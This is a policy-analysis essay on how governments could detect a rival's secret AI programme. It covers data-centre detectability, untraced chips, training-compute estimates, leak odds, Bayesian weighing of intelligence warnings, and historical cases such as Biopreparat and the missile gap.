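People who stop publishing can attract attention too. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his 1940 discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He found none, and the leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped writing about fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to tell Stalin.

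Flerov was right, but his method would work less well on AI. Nuclear physicists had published freely until 1940, so it was noticeable when they stopped. The leading American AI companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so they would look much the same from outside if they were also working for the government. Silence from DeepSeek or Moonshot would be more informative because they normally publish weights and technical reports. Even then, a rival would have to rule out a commercial motive, such as the one that probably led Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max.

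Flerov also couldn't tell how far the Americans had got. In April 1942 they had not yet built a working reactor. Stalin had better information from spies, who had reported on the British bomb project the year before.

### Building a programme nobody knows about

A wholly hidden programme needs its own chips, building, power supply and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small an AI data centre must be before outsiders can no longer find it. They conclude that a site nobody is trying to hide remains mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the chance of finding it falls sharply below that size. If a state is actively hiding a site, they think outsiders can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

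The lower figure rests on one open study, in which a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

Outsiders essentially detect a site's power use, so the number of chips a site can run at the limit depends on their efficiency. Ten megawatts will run about 10,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so 10 megawatts would support only about 4,800. Epoch AI's figures for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, work out at about 11,800 per 10 megawatts. China could therefore hide less than half as much computing with its own chips as with the mix at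 Colossus 2.

#### Are there enough untraced chips?

Epoch AI has traced all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists specialist cloud firms, government-backed projects and national laboratories among the other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of these chips too, which would leave about a million. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller, because a single owner is unlikely to hold all the untraced chips.

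It is harder to establish where AI computing power is located than who owns it. In November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the figure was 46 percent, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage roughly tripled largely because Epoch AI searched more widely, which suggests that most of the missing sites have simply not been examined yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company statements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that the two did not always match, so developers' announcements are not a safe substitute for looking at the sites.

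Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape a government that is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade goes undetected. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 15 percent of the central estimate. But journalists found dozens of dealers selling these chips, often a few hundred at a time, so a large share probably went to many separate buyers.

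A major power could afford to build a data center for a secret AI project. A site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $8 billion at Horinger's cost per unit of computing.

#### What 100,000 chips could train

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform

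100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have used more. The commentator Vladimir Nesov speculates in a LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would take to match these runs and two Chinese ones.

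| Cluster | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Kimi K3, highest estimate (3.1 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Nesov's guess for 2026 (1.3 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 96 days | 2.5 years | 40 years | 104 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 days | 91 days | 4 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 23 hours | 9 days | 146 days | 380 days |

A site at the limit of easy detection could repeat the pre-training of one of the best open-weight models in about three months. To match the largest American runs in a reasonable time, a state would need a site near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. Such a site would have more computing power than Horinger.

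These times leave out experiments and other research, which took more computing than the final training runs at all three companies that Epoch AI studied. A programme that had to do its own research would need at least twice as long. It could save some of that extra time by reading other people's papers and studying their released models. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could cut the times by up to half.

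A hidden site would also fall behind quickly unless the state kept adding chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a cluster that could complete two-thirds of the largest training run in 100 days could, a year later, complete only about a seventh of the new largest run in the same time. Better algorithms would still let the state train more capable models every year, but its rivals' algorithms would improve too. A secret programme of fixed size could therefore reach a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as breaking into most power grids, more easily than it could stay ahead of the public frontier.

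#### What they could run

Using a model widely can take as much computing power as developing it. At OpenAI's ratio of about 870,000 H100-equivalents per billion people, 100,000 H100-equivalents would serve about 115 million people. That is more than enough for any country's armed forces and intelligence services, but not for a large country's whole economy.

A state might care more about agents that work on their own. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations to generate a token. If 100,000 H100s ran at 10 percent of their peak speed, they would produce about 48 million tokens a second, enough for nearly a million agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A model ten times larger would allow about 95,000 agents. Long tasks take up a lot of memory, which could reduce both numbers severalfold. Even so, OpenAI needed only about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, so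 a hidden site too small to compete in training could still run many agents for hacking or research.

### What secrecy costs, and who might talk

A company pays for its next model partly with revenue from the last one. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and a secret programme would need comparable sums from the state every year to keep up. It would also have no customers to find faults in its models. Its staff could read published research but could not discuss their own problems with outsiders or build a public reputation, which matters to many scientists.

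Small groups can keep a discovery secret for a long time. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ acknowledged this only in 1997. American researchers had published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so GCHQ kept its secret for about 20 years after losing its lead, and it had made little practical use of the discovery. A better way of training AI models could stay hidden in much the same way, because it needs no special building and only a few people have to know it, but other researchers could also discover it independently.

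States have sometimes kept large programmes secret too. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union developed biological weapons through Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellite photographs of Biopreparat's plants could not show what the staff were making in them.

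This was remarkable for a programme of Biopreparat's size. As a rough estimate, if it employed an average of 15,000 people for 15 years, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government about the weapons, the West would have heard from about 22 of them. It heard from very few who could describe the whole programme, probably because most employees knew only their own part and Soviet citizens could seldom leave the country.

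At the same rate, a team of 200 that adapted a public model for a year would have a 2 percent chance of a leak, while a nationalised laboratory with 5,000 staff would have a 63 percent chance over two years. The rate is invented, and it would be much higher in a country where employees talk to reporters and can take a job abroad. But whatever the rate, the chance of a leak grows with the number of people and the length of the project, so adapting a public model would be easier to keep secret than either of the two larger projects.

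A state can also keep a project secret from its public but not from its rival. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Hardly any Americans outside it knew what it was for, but Soviet spies inside it were sending Moscow the design of the bomb.

### Would using the system give it away?

A state gains nothing from a decisive system it never uses, and using one has effects that others can see but may not understand. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. During the Second World War, Germany noticed that its submarines were being found too often, but never concluded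 that Britain was reading its Enigma messages on a large scale.

A secret AI system could be hard to recognise from its effects, especially in cyberattacks. If a state used its system to speed up AI research, outsiders might see no effect until the next system appeared. Wide use on a battlefield would be much more obvious, but that warning would come too late to be much use.

A state could also finish training an AI system before rivals notice, because training can take months and past secret programmes took years to discover. American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940, and Flerov noticed about two years later. Pasechnik defected some 15 years after Biopreparat began. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training in five months, and adapting a public model might take even less time. Rivals would have the most warning if the state had to build a new site, because construction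 of the largest AI data centres is hard to miss. Even those can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the state used an existing data centre, rivals would have no construction to detect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious proposal for catching secret projects. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 29 days. Satellites can't be expected to find a site that small, so the proposal would combine intelligence work with chip tracking, power records, surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. States that have not signed such an agreement have to rely on their own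 spies, satellites and whatever records they can obtain.

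## How far can a rival rely on the combined evidence?

A state with no inspectors or spies inside its rival's laboratories can watch every disclosure channel at once, but this improves its estimate of the rival's capability only if the channels fail for different reasons. In the table below, faking upward means making a system look more capable than it is, and faking downward means making it look less capable. Lateness is counted from the day the developer has a working model.

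| Channel | Easy to fake upward? | Easy to fake downward? | How late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | No: anyone can run the file on new questions | Yes: the developer can remove skills or release a weaker model | Often months: the developer decides when to publish |
| API | Rarely: customers set the tasks, though a provider could secretly resell a stronger model | Yes: filters and substitute models lower the results | Weeks or months, but usually no later than the weights |
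| Product | Partly: a low price can attract users whom quality would not | Yes: a company can leave its best model out | Later still: usage and revenue take months to build up |
| Benchmark score | Yes: the developer picks the tests, tools and number of attempts | Yes: it can test a weaker version or publish nothing | Usually launch day, sometimes before outsiders have access |
| Technical report | Yes: outsiders can't check most claims about data and internal tests | Yes: leaving things out is easy, although California punishes some false statements | Launch day or later |
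| Demonstrated result | Hardly, if a computer can check it, but the developer can hide human help and failed attempts | Yes: the developer can keep the result to itself | Sometimes early: the Riemann proof came from an unreleased model |
| Observed use | Sometimes: skilled operators or a foreign model can flatter a state's own AI | Yes: an agency can run its best model on its own computers | Often months: investigators publish long after they detect an operation |

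Watching more of a rival's public releases, products and published results makes a state surer of the rival's minimum capability. It hardly helps the state estimate the maximum, because a developer can keep its best model out of all three.

### Evidence that comes from one decision

A launch usually produces several kinds of evidence within days. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it put the model on sale and published its scores. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) wrote that the model would almost certainly become the best one with public weights, and reported allegations about paid influencers. The launch, the scores, the articles and the enthusiastic posts all followed from Moonshot's decision to launch, so treating them as four separate pieces of evidence would have counted that decision four times. If the scores had been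 misleading, articles and posts based on them would have been misleading too.

Counting repeated reports as separate evidence can make an analyst far too confident. Suppose the analyst thinks a model is equally likely to be at the frontier or not, then sees a report that is four times as likely to appear if it is than if it isn't. The probability that the model is at the frontier rises to 80 percent. Three such reports with separate causes multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 98.5 percent. If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent.

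Many sources are only partly independent of each other. Franzen cited scores from Artificial Analysis as well as from Moonshot. An outside firm's tests protect readers against a developer that misreports its results, but not against one that has tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. The Japanese and American tests of GLM-5.3 were more independent, since each government institute ran the weights itself. But both institutes used the weights Z.ai had chosen to publish, so their agreement, though good evidence about those weights, was not evidence about anything Z.ai had kept private.

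Separate companies may also have a common reason to publish. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* points out that three other Chinese laboratories announced models shortly before the Lunar New Year in January 2025, around the time of DeepSeek's R1. All three claimed that their models matched OpenAI's o1. CSIS, a Washington think tank, thinks the Chinese government probably orchestrated the timing. Companies also have their own reasons to launch before a long holiday, so the timing alone is weak evidence of coordination. Even if CSIS is right, four capable models from four teams would still be better evidence of China's ability than one, but their release so close together would not show that Chinese progress had suddenly sped up.

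A shared cause matters even more when a rival state finds no public evidence of a model. A government that orders a company to keep a model secret stops the release, the API, the scores and the technical report, so the absence of all four may be no more reassuring than the absence of one. The rival state learns more by adding a source that the order would not affect, such as an informant or a victim's computer logs.

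### What is a year without warning worth?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret system a year ahead of anything public. If the system exists, the analyst's sources have a probability *d* of producing a warning within a year. If it doesn't exist, they still have a 5 percent chance of producing a false alarm. After a year without a warning, the probability that the system exists is

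0.10(1 − *d*) / [0.10(1 − *d*) + 0.90 × 0.95]

Of 1,000 imaginary rivals, 100 have the secret system and 900 don't. Over a year, 855 of the 900 produce no warning. If *d*, the chance of detecting a secret system, is 60 percent, 40 of the 100 secret systems also go unnoticed, so the probability that a rival with no warnings has one is 40 in 895, or about 4.5 percent. If poor sources reduce *d* to 20 percent, 80 go unnoticed and the probability is 80 in 935, or about 8.6 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent the analyst started with.

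A warning would also leave doubt. The better sources produce 45 false warnings for every 60 true ones, so a warning raises the probability to only 57 percent. With the poorer sources it rises to 31 percent, so a state that sabotaged its rival because of one warning would be attacking a harmless programme about two times in three.

A second source with the same 60 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate would help a good deal if it failed independently of the first. In that case, a year without an alarm from either would lower the probability to about 1.9 percent. If the same security measures defeated both sources, the probability would stay at about 4.5 percent.

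All these inputs are invented, and *d* is the hardest to estimate. For a small team adapting a public model, *d* might well be below 20 percent. Quiet years also can't be counted as independent evidence, because a state that hid its programme well last year will probably do so again.

The difference between 4.5 and 8.6 percent matters for some decisions but not others. If a surprise would cost 100 units and a defence that fully prevented it would cost 1, the defence is worth buying at either probability. If the defence cost 6, it would be worth buying at 8.6 percent but not at 4.5.

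### What American officials believed about Chinese AI

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and later a co-author of the MAIM proposal, put the American lead at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. CSIS describes a similar conventional wisdom in Washington before R1, which held that American companies could afford huge computing budgets and had the best Nvidia chips, and that export controls would keep those chips from China.

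Schmidt changed his mind before R1 came out. At Harvard in November 2024, he said that he and other experts had known they could not stop software from spreading but had "figured you could constrain hardware", and that Chinese companies now seemed to have assembled enough chips anyway (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind, and named Alibaba's Qwen among the models that had convinced him.

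OpenAI had given the government a much better estimate. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024, the company told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up, and called it a jarring moment for the US government as well. The timing was right, but the officials had no comparable warning about who would close the gap.

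DeepSeek's R1 corrected the belief that China was years behind. Days after its release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, compared it with OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. R1 also changed views on how much computing power a leading model needs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said DeepSeek had shown that the amount was much smaller than people had believed.

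Public evidence of Chinese progress was available before R1 came as a surprise. DeepSeek had released V3 the month before, and Schmidt had noticed the progress of other Chinese models in time to revise his view. This evidence was informative, but the people who relied on chip counts gave it too little weight.

Some of the reaction then went too far the other way. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, although CSIS pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on American-made hardware and that cheaper AI could increase demand for chips. Many people also mistook DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for the full cost of developing V3. By March CSIS was warning against complacency in milder terms. Lim (2025) quoted CSIS's view that it was unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*.

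Much the same thing happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The day after the launch, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone, based largely on rankings by the company Arena. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI had found the model well below the American frontier in hacking. A strong release is good evidence against a complacent estimate, but one day of leaderboard results is not enough to support a new estimate.

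#### Current assessments

President Trump's AI Action Plan made CAISI responsible for assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI and the state of international competition. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. Sacks, by then out of government, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against heavy regulation. He had made the same argument in June 2025, when CIO Dive quoted him as saying that China was perhaps three to six months behind. A small lead helps that argument, so his figures deserve some caution, although his later estimate gave the United States a larger lead.

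The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, released in March, calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says it aims to replace the United States as global leader by 2030. The section on AI doesn't estimate the gap between the two countries. Dawn reported that the previous year's assessment also named 2030 as China's target.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that says Chinese models perform near the frontier but attributes much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a released Chinese model shows what China can do with access to American AI, and may overstate what it could do after losing that access. The report has a classified annex, so officials may have better evidence than the public.

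### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated a rival, as CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, official estimators judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they lowered the number to 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviets had deployed only two missiles by the end of 1960.

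The agencies knew a lot about the missile itself. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote in a draft briefing note in February 1961 that he was confident the United States had detected virtually all successful test launches. Analysts could use these launches to work out the missile's range and make tolerable estimates of its accuracy and warhead. But evidence about production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no number. They gave one because the threat was too important to leave out of defence plans.

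Outsiders can measure a released AI model quite well and still know little about how widely the rival uses it or what else the rival has built.

The estimators decided that the Soviets could have deployed missiles even though there was no firm evidence of it. That was reasonable, since they could not monitor most of the Soviet Union. But it meant that their estimate depended almost entirely on an assumption they had made beforehand, that Soviet leaders would build missiles quickly because they could and because the missiles were so valuable. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviets had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. British analysts with much the same intelligence started from different assumptions and came closer, though they did worse on shorter-range missiles.

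Much of the other apparent evidence had a common source. Sputnik, the missile tests and Nikita Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" all came from a government that wanted to look strong. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from high estimates, consistently gave the highest ones, and Democrats used them against the Eisenhower administration.

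The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that analysts also often leaned towards the worst plausible case because underestimating the threat could lead to defeat. The Arms Control Association says that until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could build, rather than what they probably would build.

In both the missile gap and the R1 surprise, people misjudged a rival's achievements by inferring them from its resources. American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because they thought the Soviets would build all the missiles their industry allowed. More than sixty years later, many experts underestimated China because they thought it could not build a leading model with the chips it had. Direct evidence corrected both beliefs. DeepSeek published R1, but the Soviets did not want to reveal how few missiles they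 had, and the Americans needed satellites to find out.

### Which decisions can rest on a lower bound?

#### Export policy

A lower bound is often enough to decide what to sell or withhold. If a downloadable Chinese model can already perform a task, refusing to sell China an American model for that task achieves little. Similarly, R1 was enough to show that chip controls had not kept China years behind.

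A lower bound on a rival's capability can't show that export controls are working. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors. If the public gap widens to nine months, the controls may be the cause, or Chinese companies may have started withholding their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max's weights. Washington would need evidence about unreleased models, or at least about chips, to tell which.

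The gap between models is also a poor measure of the gap between chips. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that after Sacks said in 2025 that China was three to six months behind, the White House clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. But mistakes in export policy are easier to correct than mistakes in the other two uses, because a government can revise export rules when better evidence arrives.

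#### Warning of surprise

One strong result can justify raising the alarm. When Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, a government could start repairing its own networks without knowing whether China had something better. But ruling out a surprise requires an upper limit on the rival's capability, which the public channels don't provide.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to collect information from Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and company computer systems so they can warn of imminent risks from Chinese AI. These sources would be valuable because they aren't automatically cut off when a developer stops publishing. They still might not be enough. According to IFP, American companies disclose most information about automated AI research, including how much better their internal models are than their public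 ones, only voluntarily or not at all. The US government can't expect a full account of Chinese companies if it has trouble learning this about companies under its own laws.

#### Checking compliance with a limit

A state that has agreed to limit its AI needs to know that its rival is keeping to the same limit. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares follows the rules and establish that it has no large undeclared computing operations. The second task requires an upper bound on everything the state might be doing, including in places that outsiders have not found.

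Public releases can sometimes prove a violation. Under the proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a new model with DeepSeek-V3's reported training compute would have used more than three times the limit. But the state that released it could say it was trained before the ban. Releasing only small models would not show whether a state had complied.

Baker and colleagues therefore want several largely independent layers of verification, each of which could be enough on its own if fully developed, so that a trick that defeats one would not defeat the rest. They think rivals could probably get around the monitoring devices in and around chips until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying need less preparation, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on them, but their effectiveness is unclear. In the earlier example,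 there was still a 4.5 percent chance of a secret system after fairly good sources had found no sign of one for a year. A government might accept that risk when it sets export rules, which it can change, but not when being wrong would mean that its rival gets a decisive system first.
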